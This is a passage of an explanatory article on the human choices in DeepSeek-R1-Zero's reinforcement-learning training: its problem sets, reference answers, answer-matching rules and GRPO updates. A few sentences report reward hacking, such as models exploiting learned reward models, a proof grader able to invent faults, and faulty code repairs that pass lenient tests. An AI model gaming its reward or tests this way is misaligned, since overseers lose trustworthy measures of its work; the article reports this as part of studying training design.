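# Human choices in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero: problems, answers, prompt template and format reward

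## What did DeepSeek-R1-Zero claim to learn without?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1. It works through problems in mathematics, programming and science by writing out long reasoning before giving an answer. DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text and improved it by trial and error, rewarding correct answers and giving it no worked solutions to copy. The "Zero" echoes AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned without records of human games.

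DeepSeek posted its first report on the two models that January. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), in September, and the company revised the text again in January 2026. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 might have influenced almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025.

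DeepSeek wrote that R1-Zero explored ways of reasoning "independent of human priors". In the broad sense, a human prior is anything people put into training that makes some behaviours likelier than others before the model has tried them. R1-Zero had many priors of this kind. People picked its problems, stored the answers, wrote the program that compares answers, wrote the prompt that tells the model to think first, and set a reward for using the right tags. DeepSeek seems to have meant something narrower by the phrase.

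### Copying solutions and rewarding answers

A base model is a language model trained only to predict which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in a passage. Training improves its predictions by adjusting the numbers inside the network, called parameters. R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. When given a question, a base model continues the text in some plausible way, which might be an answer or more questions from the same exam.

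The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and training makes each desired output more probable, token by token. To teach reasoning this way, people have to write worked solutions, and the model learns to produce similar steps. Such solutions are slow and expensive to gather. DeepSeek's researchers also object that people's written solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking that went into them. A textbook derivation, for example, runs straight from the first line to the last. On this argument, a model that copies such derivations has less chance to learn that checking a line or abandoning an approach can help.

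In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of being shown good ones. Each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the version that shaped most chatbots, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's rankings which responses they tend to prefer. An outcome reward is much cruder. It depends only on the final answer, not the steps that led to it, and is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

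Developers normally did fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek did the same in its earlier work on mathematics. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research ideas grew out of one another, traces R1-Zero to dissatisfaction with that approach. DeepSeek wrote that the earlier work "heavily depended on supervised data". The company therefore skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers now call this zero RL, or R1-Zero-like training.

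*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) repeated DeepSeek's recipe on a range of open base models and found sizeable gains in accuracy. It also found some support for DeepSeek's objection to conventional fine-tuning, since starting from a fine-tuned model seemed to limit the more advanced reasoning behaviours. Reward design and problem difficulty, both of which people choose, were among the factors that shaped the results.

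### One training step

Each step of the R1-Zero run used 32 problems. DeepSeek wrapped every problem in the same fixed text, the prompt template, and had the current model generate 16 complete outputs, called rollouts, for each problem, which made 512 rollouts per step. The model samples its words with some randomness, so the 16 rollouts for a problem differ. On a moderately difficult problem, a few will reach the right answer and the rest will go wrong in various ways.

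Ordinary programs then scored the model's responses. DeepSeek-AI lists an answer matcher, a code executor and a format checker among the parts of its scoring module. For a mathematics problem, the matcher compares the model's final answer with the stored reference answer. For a programming problem, the executor runs the submitted code against tests. The format checker checks only the layout of the response.

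The scores then have to become instructions for changing the model, and here DeepSeek used an algorithm of its own, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It judges each rollout against the others for the same problem. If the 16 rewards are r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage means that the update will make the rollout more probable, a negative one that it will make it less so, and the size sets how hard it pushes.

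If 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, and we ignore the format score, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one rollout is right, it gets about +3.87 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. In general, when a share p of the group is right, the right rollouts get √((1−p)/p) and the wrong ones get −√(p/(1−p)). Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward a rare success on a hard problem and strongly away from a rare failure on an easy one.

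When all 16 rollouts for a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if every guess is wrong there is "no learning signal whatsoever", so the method needs a decent guesser to begin with. The same is true of a problem the model always gets right. The model learns from problems it solves only some of the time, so when people choose the problems, their difficulty matters as well as their subject.

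The update itself raises the average, over the group, of this quantity:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability the model now gives to rollout i, divided by the probability it gave when it generated that rollout. Raising ρᵢ improves the objective when the advantage is positive, but only up to 1+ε, and lowering it helps when the advantage is negative, but only down to 1−ε. This clipping stops one lucky rollout from changing the model too much in a single update. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β, a small number, sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model (every 400 steps, in the settings it published for a smaller, 32-billion-parameter run of the same kind), so the penalty slows the model's drift without keeping it close to where it started.

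Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the main alternative to GRPO, needs an extra network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial output. This is hard to predict when the rest of the output may contradict what came before. GRPO omits this network and compares each output's reward with the group average. Scientific American describes this as the model scoring its own attempts, which is slightly inaccurate, since programs do the scoring and the group only supplies the comparison. GRPO also does not appear to be the main reason for the result. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO mostly reduced the computation and tuning required.

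The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so every token in a successful rollout is reinforced equally, including dead ends and filler. Kambhampati thinks people forget this. He told Science News that it is strange to train only on outcomes and then believe that the system "learned something about the process". If he means that outcome rewards cannot change how a model works, that seems too strong, because a habit that appears more often in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones will become more common. But his warning is fair for any single passage of reasoning, which may have been reinforced only because the rollout ended in a correct answer.

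### The run and its result

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The base model had cost about $6 million to make, according to Scientific American, so the trial-and-error stage added roughly 3 per cent to the cost.

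R1-Zero's headline result was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Its score, averaged over repeated attempts at each problem, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. People took the method seriously in January 2025 because of this result.

DeepSeek's researchers also looked at how the model's writing changed. Three people drew up a list of reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the researchers counted them through the run. The words became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. No rule in the reward asked for any of these words. This is the main exhibit for the view that the model came upon reflection by itself, although a count of words cannot tell whether the model picked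 up a new habit or began to use an old one more often. (How much pretraining had already supplied is a separate question with its own experiments.)

An outcome reward of this sort improves what it measures, but other behavior can get worse. On IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, the base model scored 58.6 and R1-Zero scored 46.6. DeepSeek had not rewarded that kind of obedience, beyond the required layout. R1-Zero's outputs also mixed Chinese and English, sometimes so much that they were hard to read.

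### What DeepSeek claimed

In January 2025, DeepSeek set out to see whether language models could learn to reason "without any supervised data". Taken literally, this claim is too broad, since a stored answer to a problem is a label, and labelled data is ordinarily considered supervised data. In the abstract as revised in January 2026, DeepSeek describes the method as "obviating the need for human-labeled reasoning trajectories", where a trajectory is the written path from question to answer. This claim is narrower and more defensible, because the model had answers to aim at but no human-written reasoning to follow.

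The phrase about human priors continues this line of thought. It comes at the end of a passage on fine-tuning, directly after the complaint that people's solutions omit reflection and checking. The full claim is that R1-Zero allows "direct exploration of reasoning patterns by the model itself", independent of such priors. This means the model is free to explore how to reason, and the claim doesn't cover where the questions came from.

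DeepSeek's third claim is about the prompt template, which asks for reasoning first and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The company says it limited the template to that structure, "avoiding any content-specific biases". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, describes the same prompt as constraining the model's outputs to a specific reasoning format. Both descriptions can be true, but it is harder to settle whether a required structure can be free of content.

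The later model, DeepSeek-R1, helps clarify what the company means by a human prior, because DeepSeek deliberately added some to it. R1's training began with a small set of "cold-start" examples. To make them, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's successful reasoning, had human annotators rewrite some of it in a natural conversational style, used those examples to prompt a language model to rewrite more, and had people check the results. The examples are written in the first person and begin with understanding the problem, followed by reasoning, reflection and verification. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns, while R1 usually writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that R1's vivid style mostly reflects the company's own engineering.

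For DeepSeek, a human prior is a style of thinking that people design and teach by example. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* quotes the January 2025 report as saying that the researchers "observe better performance against DeepSeek-R1-Zero" once they use such data. The stage-by-stage figures published later are more mixed. The first intermediate version of R1, trained on the cold-start examples, scored 71.7 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, against R1-Zero's 46.6, but only 59.0% on AIME against R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower AIME score to the small size of the example set. The finished R1 recovered to 79.8% on AIME, but on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it still scored 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. R1 differs from R1-Zero in too many ways for these scores to prove much, but they suggest that dropping the demonstrations did little harm to R1-Zero's mathematics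 and mostly made it less readable and worse at following instructions.

### What it removed and what it kept

DeepSeek-R1-Zero did learn without demonstrations or learned reward models. After pretraining, it never trained on examples of anyone else's reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because a model in long training tends to exploit their weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking. It saw this in related work, where the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek also tried and abandoned process reward models, which grade each step of a solution separately. It found steps hard to define and judge, and expected the grader to be exploitable anyway. Using a process reward model would also have required someone to decide what a good step looks like, which would have built a human view of good reasoning directly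 into the training.

DeepSeek does not claim to have removed all other human input. In its conclusion, DeepSeek says the method needs "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources". People chose the questions and built the verifier, which is the program that extracts the final answer and checks whether it is correct.

DeepSeek also doesn't claim that the base model had never seen human reasoning. The model had learned from the web, which contains a great deal of mathematics and code and some text written by other companies' models. Science News reports that V3 Base also had conventional supervised training, but it seems to have confused two model names. DeepSeek uses "DeepSeek-V3" for the model after that training and "DeepSeek-V3-Base" for the model before it, which is where R1-Zero starts.

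### The reward written out

All of this fits into one line. For a problem q and a rollout o, the reward is

R(q, o) = 1[M(E(o), a*(q))] + F(o)

where q comes from a set of problems D, and the model generates o after reading T(q), the problem inside its template. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose somebody puts into D the question of how likely two fair dice are to total seven, with 1/6 as the reference answer a*. The template T adds the instructions about thinking and answering, and the model writes a page of reasoning that ends with an answer. The extraction rule E pulls that answer, say 0.1667, from the text. The matching rule M then determines whether 0.1667 counts as the same answer as 1/6, and training makes the whole page of reasoning more or less likely depending on the result. Separately, the format check F checks whether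 the tags are where they should be.

People fixed all six of these parts (D, a*, E, M, T and F) before training began. They also fixed other things, such as the number of rollouts per problem and the maximum output length, but these six determine what counts as a problem and what counts as solving it.

The expression also puts DeepSeek's claim in its strongest form, since no term grades the reasoning itself. The accuracy term uses only E(o), which discards everything except the final answer, and F checks that the reasoning has a place without checking its content. If human choices shaped how R1-Zero thinks, apart from what the base model already contained, they did so mostly indirectly, through the problems it was given, the answers that were accepted, and the template and format it had to follow. The next four sections cover the problems, the reference answers with the extraction and matching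 rules, the template, and the format check, in that order.

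## Which problems was it trained on, and which were left out?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on the problems in its problem set, D in the formula above. DeepSeek describes this set in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. All the problems are in Chinese or English.

| Kind | Number | Material | What counts as solving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam questions and contest problems, from regional contests to international olympiads | A number, expression or equation that matches the reference answer |
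| Algorithm contests | 17,000 | Problems like those on the practice sites Codeforces and LeetCode | A program that passes a hidden set of tests |
| Bug fixes | 8,000 | Real fault reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code | Corrected code that passes every test |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions with four to eight options | The right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web and synthetic puzzles | The right option or number |

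Chemistry makes up 46.5% of the science questions, biology 30.7%, physics 15.5%, and other subjects such as health and medicine 7.3%. For the logic set, DeepSeek took brain teasers, classic puzzles and knowledge-heavy questions from the web, all in multiple-choice form so that they could be marked objectively. The set's synthetic problems include ciphers, questions about the inputs and outputs of programs, and the 24 game, in which the player combines given numbers to make 24. They also include Zebra puzzles, in which the player uses clues about a row of houses to work out who lives where and owns what.

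The choice of languages for the training problems may have affected R1-Zero's writing. DeepSeek reports in its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that the later R1 mixed languages in its reasoning during training, particularly when the prompts came in several languages.

It isn't certain that R1-Zero trained on exactly these problems, though the kinds of problem are better established than the exact mix. DeepSeek's description covers the reinforcement learning data for the whole R1 project, including 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness that it added for R1. The totals also don't match R1-Zero's training run. The run drew 32 problems at each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in all, and DeepSeek says this amounted to 1.6 epochs (passes through the whole set). That implies about 208,000 distinct problems, a figure DeepSeek doesn't itself give. It lists only 80,000 or 88,000, because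 it counts 17,000 coding problems in total in its table but 17,000 plus 8,000 bug fixes in its text. The gap remains unexplained. Including the helpfulness and harmlessness questions would bring the list to at most 166,000, and R1-Zero had no reward model to score those with.

### What a contest problem has already settled

One question from the 2024 AIME shows what contest problems are like. Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four at random. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers come up, and the grand prize if all four do. The probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize, is m/n in lowest terms. Find m + n. (The probability is 1/115, so the answer is 116.)

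Whoever wrote this question did much of the thinking in advance. The writer made the draw random, which gives the solver something to calculate, and picked the one quantity worth calculating. The question contains every fact the solver needs and nothing misleading. The writer has solved it and so knows that school-level counting is enough. The odd request for m + n is there to turn a fraction into a whole number, which is easy to mark.

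R1-Zero's mathematics problems gave it little practice at deciding what to consider, finding the relevant facts, or accepting a rough answer when some facts are missing. Someone wondering whether to buy lottery tickets, for example, has to decide whether the odds are the right thing to look at and find out how the draw works before she can calculate anything.

The choice of problems also favoured some habits over others. When every problem has an answer, a model that keeps trying until it finds one will do better than a model that stops to check whether the question makes sense. A rollout that ends in a sound objection to the question gets the same zero for accuracy as one that ends in a wrong number. Knowing that contest answers are usually tidy also helps, because an ugly intermediate result then suggests a mistake. A set of problems can therefore favour a style of reasoning without including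 any worked solutions, though these effects are inferred from how the reward works and not measured.

The bug fixes are a partial exception. Each starts with someone's complaint about real software, and the model has to work out what the complaint means and where the fault is. But someone has already decided that the behaviour is a fault, and the tests determine what counts as a repair.

### The missing proofs

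DeepSeek deliberately excluded proofs, a large part of mathematics, "because it is difficult to determine their correctness". This reason concerns marking and has no bearing on whether proofs are good practice for reasoning. A program can easily check a numerical answer such as 116 against the correct one, but two correct proofs of the same theorem may hardly share a line, and a wrong proof can closely resemble a right one.

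Other kinds of mathematical work also have no reference answer, such as guessing which statements might be true, looking for definitions that make a subject easier, and judging which questions deserve years of effort. DeepSeek hardly needed a rule to exclude this work, since exams and contests rarely include it. The remaining mathematics was mostly working out a definite answer from given facts.

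A new way to check answers can make more kinds of problems usable for training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains models to find counterexamples, which are cases that show a general claim is false, and uses a separate symbolic checker for each theorem. Counterexamples suit this method because checking one is usually far easier than finding it. It is hard to see how a similar checker could judge whether a definition is good.

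### How DeepSeek brought proofs back

DeepSeek returned to proofs in November 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes two limits of rewarding final answers. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to match. The paper reports that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted other proofs with obvious errors.

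To solve this, the researchers trained a second model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward. Setting this up took a lot of human judgement. They first wrote a rubric that gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and had an existing model attempt them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts using the rubric.

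The grading model reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the grading model's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its response follows the required layout. A score of 0.5 for a proof to which the expert gave 0 therefore earns half the reward. But this left a loophole, because the model could give a bad proof the right score and invent the faults. So experts also scored the written analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a third model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults are real and justify the score. Once the meta-verifier's score was part of the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. (The meta-verifier itself supplied those quality scores, so they are not independent evidence.)

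The proof-writing model then trained against the grader. It wrote each proof and assessed it, with the proof's grade making up 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment 0.24. As the proofs improved, the grader needed new training examples. Experts labelled these at first, with help from the grader's analyses. In the last two rounds, labelling was fully automatic. The grader analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported.

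The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Both results required a lot of computation per problem.

Reinforcement learning could evidently handle proofs once the reward no longer depended on matching an answer. This required expert judgement about the reasoning itself, which R1-Zero's reward had avoided. Some of this judgement is a matter of convention. For example, the rubric requires anyone who cites a published result to prove it too. This makes sense in an olympiad, but research mathematicians cite one another's theorems all the time. The new problems also still came from contests, so someone else had already chosen and stated what the model was to prove.

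A proof written in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean is correct if it compiles, so no expert has to read it. Someone still has to choose the theorems and state them correctly in that language.

### Open problem sets make similar choices

Research groups that repeat DeepSeek's training method often use public problem sets, whose builders faced the same difficulty with marking answers. NuminaMath, a collection of roughly 860,000 problems, is a common starting point. Its largest part, about 275,000 problems, comes from Chinese school exams. About 150,000 more come from olympiad-level contests, and another 150,000 are synthetic grade-school word problems.

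*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) started with 643,374 problems from most of NuminaMath and two smaller collections, and ended with 251,122. Each problem had to have a single correct answer that was hard to guess, that a program could verify, and that was in closed form, such as a number or a formula. The filters identified 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts and 40,509 proofs. About three quarters of the proofs came from the olympiad problems, so excluding proofs mainly affected some of the most advanced material.

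Albalak and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right option without reasoning correctly. They later recovered about 47,000 problems by having a language model rewrite such questions without the options. DeepSeek kept its multiple-choice questions, which make up at least a quarter of its listed reasoning problems. If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, there is a 99% chance that at least one rollout in a group of 16 will be correct, and GRPO will then reinforce the whole of that rollout. Much of the effect of these guesses should cancel out over many questions, but they make the training signal noisier.

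*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, goes further and changes the questions to make their answers easier to check. Some of the original answers were expressions such as (a + √b)/c, which a program can easily misread. The researchers had a language model rewrite these questions so that the answer became a + b + c. One rewritten question asks for the volume of a tetrahedron, gives the answer's form as k/m, and asks for k + m. The solver now knows in advance that the volume is a fraction, and has to finish with an addition unrelated to the geometry.

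The researchers borrowed this idea from AIME, which was also their main test. Training on the resulting 17,000 problems raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from near 0% to 50%. The practice problems and the test shared a format that people had designed for easy marking, though this doesn't mean that the researchers leaked any answers. Papers from 2026 still use the format. *Re²* trains on the same set, and *ReDiPPO* adds 40,188 problems from another collection, again only ones with whole-number answers.

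People also choose how hard the problems are. During training, *DAPO* discards problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, since they give GRPO no training signal, and draws others until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%. Other groups use existing models to filter problems before training. For most of their sources, Albalak and colleagues dropped any problem that neither of two of Meta's Llama models had solved in repeated attempts. They wanted to remove problems with wrong stored answers, but concede that they very likely also lost some of the hardest problems with correct answers.

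*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to filter its training problems. R1 tried each problem up to eight times, and the researchers kept a problem only if R1's most common answer was right. They then removed the problems that R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens, which left about 49,000. DeepSeek's original choice of problems may therefore influence which problems later models are trained on, through what R1 learned to do.

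### What changes with the domain

If a base model already knows how to reason, it might not matter much which problems it practises on, since any of them could bring the ability out. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* with Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They applied reinforcement learning to base models from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each model on 3,000 problems from a single domain, then tested it on all six.

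The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when it was trained on other domains, but it improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when it was trained on those. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models' pretraining had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so that further training on almost any domain brings those skills out, while less familiar skills need training of their own. Scores on hard tests such as AIME gained considerably less from training on other domains than scores on easy tests did.

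The gap was widest on Zebra puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full Guru set scored 39.4 on them, against 0.6 for a model from the *SimpleRL-Zoo* project and 1.0 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, both trained mainly on mathematics. The comparison favours the Guru model because Guru contains Zebra puzzles, and the models' training also differed in other ways. But the mathematics-trained models were not weak in general. The larger Open-Reasoner-Zero beat its Guru counterpart on AIME by 47.5% to 34.9%, but scored only 0.5 on the puzzles. Skill at contest mathematics carried over little to a task that consists almost entirely of deduction from clues.

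The domain also affected how much the models wrote. DeepSeek describes the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". But when Cheng and colleagues trained models on one domain at a time, with the same algorithm and all-or-nothing scoring, responses grew longer on mathematics and science, shorter on code, logic and tables, and barely changed on simulation. R1-Zero may well have learned without being taught that long reasoning helps, but whether it helps seems to depend on the training problems.

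Training on harder problems can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced their full mathematics set with a harder selection from it, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 21.7% on AIME but fell from 82.3% to 73.1% on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar experiment on a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, with 5,000 problems per domain. Their logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The gains, in percentage points, were:

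| Practised on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve scores on the puzzles. Scores were also higher when mathematics came before science, at 83% on the mathematics test and 41% on the science test, compared with 78% and 25% in the reverse order.

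Some of these gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The science test has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%, but the untrained model scored only about 10%. It must often have failed to give an answer that the checker could read. The mathematics gains are similarly doubtful. The model started at around 40% here, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same base model at 71.6% on the same test under different settings. Training in any domain could teach a model to finish its response and state an answer clearly, which would look like transfer. This can't explain the logic scores, where every run started at about 21% and only training on logic took the model to 98%.

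*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares domains by the minimum accuracy that can be guaranteed statistically, rather than by test scores. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other domain, but training on other domains left the minimum for mathematics unchanged or slightly lower. Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that mathematics was the easiest domain to improve by training on other domains. Transfer was lopsided in both studies, but its direction for mathematics may depend on the models and the measure.

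Yin and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of problems matters less than all this suggests. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts in each run, varying both the prompts and the reward. Training on contest mathematics with an answer checker raised its score on the mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model without reference answers, raised it to 79.2%. The two trained models also scored about the same on HumanEval. They differed greatly in open-ended conversation, where the chat-trained model won 61.2% of the time on one standard comparison and the mathematics-trained model won 29.9%.

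The chat run still depended on human choices, because its reward model was trained on human preferences. Yin and colleagues also didn't test logic puzzles, where the domain mattered most in the other two experiments. Together, the experiments suggest that the choice of problems matters least for skills the base model has nearly acquired and most for those it has hardly encountered. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so R1-Zero might have improved at easier mathematics even with quite different problems. This is less clear for AIME, where training on mathematics led to a higher score than training on chat even in the experiment by Yin and colleagues (14.3% against 11.7%).

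It is uncertain how far this applies to R1-Zero, because its base model has about twenty times as many parameters as the largest model in these transfer experiments. A larger model may have more partly learned skills that training on unrelated problems can bring out. Cheng and colleagues saw a hint of this at 32 billion parameters, where training in other domains began to help slightly with problems about tables.

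## What does a reference answer decide?

Each of R1-Zero's mathematics problems came with a reference answer, written a* in the reward formula. The extraction rule E and the matching rule M determine whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer.

The true answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people decide how the model has to write its answer and how exact it must be. In science and programming, they also decide much of what counts as correct. Sometimes they store a wrong answer as the reference.

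### How a program marks an answer

The program first has to find the answer. DeepSeek required the model to give it in a set format, for example inside a box drawn with a typesetting command. The program reads only what is in the box. If a rollout has the right answer in its last sentence but no box, a strict program finds no answer to mark.

The program then parses the answer, turning a string of characters into a mathematical object, so that a typeset fraction and a plain 1/6 become the same number. It compares this object with the reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *DeepSeek-R1* describes no partial credit for mathematics, so a solution that goes wrong only in its last line gets the same 0 as a nonsensical one.

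Marking programs differ mainly in how well they parse answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared three popular ones. One mostly compares strings of characters, while the other two interpret the typesetting first and so recognize more equivalent answers. DeepSeek later used SymPy, an algebra library, to compare answers when selecting R1-Zero's correct solutions for R1's cold-start examples. R1-Zero's own matcher may have worked differently.

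### A contest problem from 1981

DeepSeek printed an excerpt, which it calls an "aha moment", to illustrate how R1-Zero learned to rethink. In it, an intermediate version of the model is solving for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a+x)) = x, where a > 1. Partway through the algebra, the model stops, writes that it has had an aha moment and returns to the original equation.

The problem is number 29 from the 1981 American High School Mathematics Examination. Art of Problem Solving's *1981 AHSME Problems/Problem 29* gives it with its five answer options and a worked solution. A short way to solve it is to write y for √(a+x). Then y² = a + x, and squaring the original equation gives x² = a − y. Subtracting the second from the first gives

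y² − x² = x + y

The left side is (y − x)(y + x). Since x equals a square root, it can't be negative, so y + x is positive and we can divide by it. This leaves y − x = 1, or √(a+x) = x + 1. Squaring again gives x² + x + 1 − a = 0, which has only one solution that isn't negative. The "sum" is therefore just that solution:

(√(4a−3) − 1)/2

R1-Zero used a riskier method in the excerpt. It squared the equation twice and got x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. This equation has four real solutions, but only one satisfies the original. The four solutions add up to 0, so a solver who forgets to check them will give 0 as the answer.

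The correct answer can also be written as √(a − 3/4) − 1/2. If the reference answer is in the first form, a program that compares characters will reject the second. A better program can subtract one expression from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero, or it can compare their values at several choices of a. At a = 7, for example, both expressions equal 2. Checking only one value isn't enough, because at a = 3 both expressions equal 1, but so does the wrong answer (a − 1)/2.

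The organizers of the 1981 contest avoided this difficulty by asking for the letter of a multiple-choice option, but a student could find the letter without doing the algebra. When a = 3, for example, the solution is x = 1, which rules out every option but E, according to a note on the Art of Problem Solving page. DeepSeek prints the question without its options. Somebody seems to have removed them, at DeepSeek or earlier, which made the answer harder to guess and harder to mark.

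Suppose 6 of 16 rollouts solve the problem, and four write the answer in the first form and two in the second. If the matcher accepts both forms, all six get an advantage of +1.29. If it accepts only the first, the four that used it get +1.73 and the other two get −0.58, the same as the ten that got the problem wrong. The update then makes everything in those two rollouts less likely, including the correct algebra.

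A lucky guess, however, gets full marks. If the model tries a = 3, 7 and 13, it will find the solutions 1, 2 and 3, and it could guess the formula from this pattern without proving anything. Rewarding that guess is a mistake if the designers want valid reasoning, but not if they want only correct answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic marking.

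### What counts as right in each subject

In mathematics, people have to decide which differences between two answers matter. Huang and colleagues give the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which can be the same angle, and 3 hours and 180 minutes. People have to think of such cases beforehand and write a rule for each into the program. They also have to decide how much rounding to allow. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which one checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small percentage of error. Such an allowance makes sense for a measurement, but in a counting problem an answer that is off by one is wrong.

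These settings greatly affect how many correct answers a checker accepts. In the same audit, four configurations of widely used checkers graded rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

DeepSeek's science questions are multiple choice, so checking an answer against the key is trivial, and all the judgement goes into writing the key. DeepSeek says the model must choose the "most scientifically accurate" option, which suggests that some of the others may be partly right. Suppose a question asks why a helium balloon rises. One option says that helium is lighter than air, and another says that the balloon weighs less than the air it displaces. A physics teacher might accept the first from a twelve-year-old but insist on the second from an undergraduate. The key determines which standard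 applies, and the model gets no credit for the other answer.

For programming problems, tests replace the stored answer. DeepSeek's tests for contest problems check a program's speed as well as its output, so whoever sets the time limit decides how efficient a solution must be to count as correct.

Tests tend to err by being too lenient, since a faulty program passes if no test covers the case where it fails. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave the HumanEval programming tasks 80 times as many tests, which lowered the share of solutions that passed by up to 28.9%. In another study, an automated attacker looked for incorrect repairs that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

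### How DeepSeek built tests for contest problems

DeepSeek's account of R1's cold-start data describes how the company made some of its own tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, both programming contest sites. The sites don't publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had to make substitutes.

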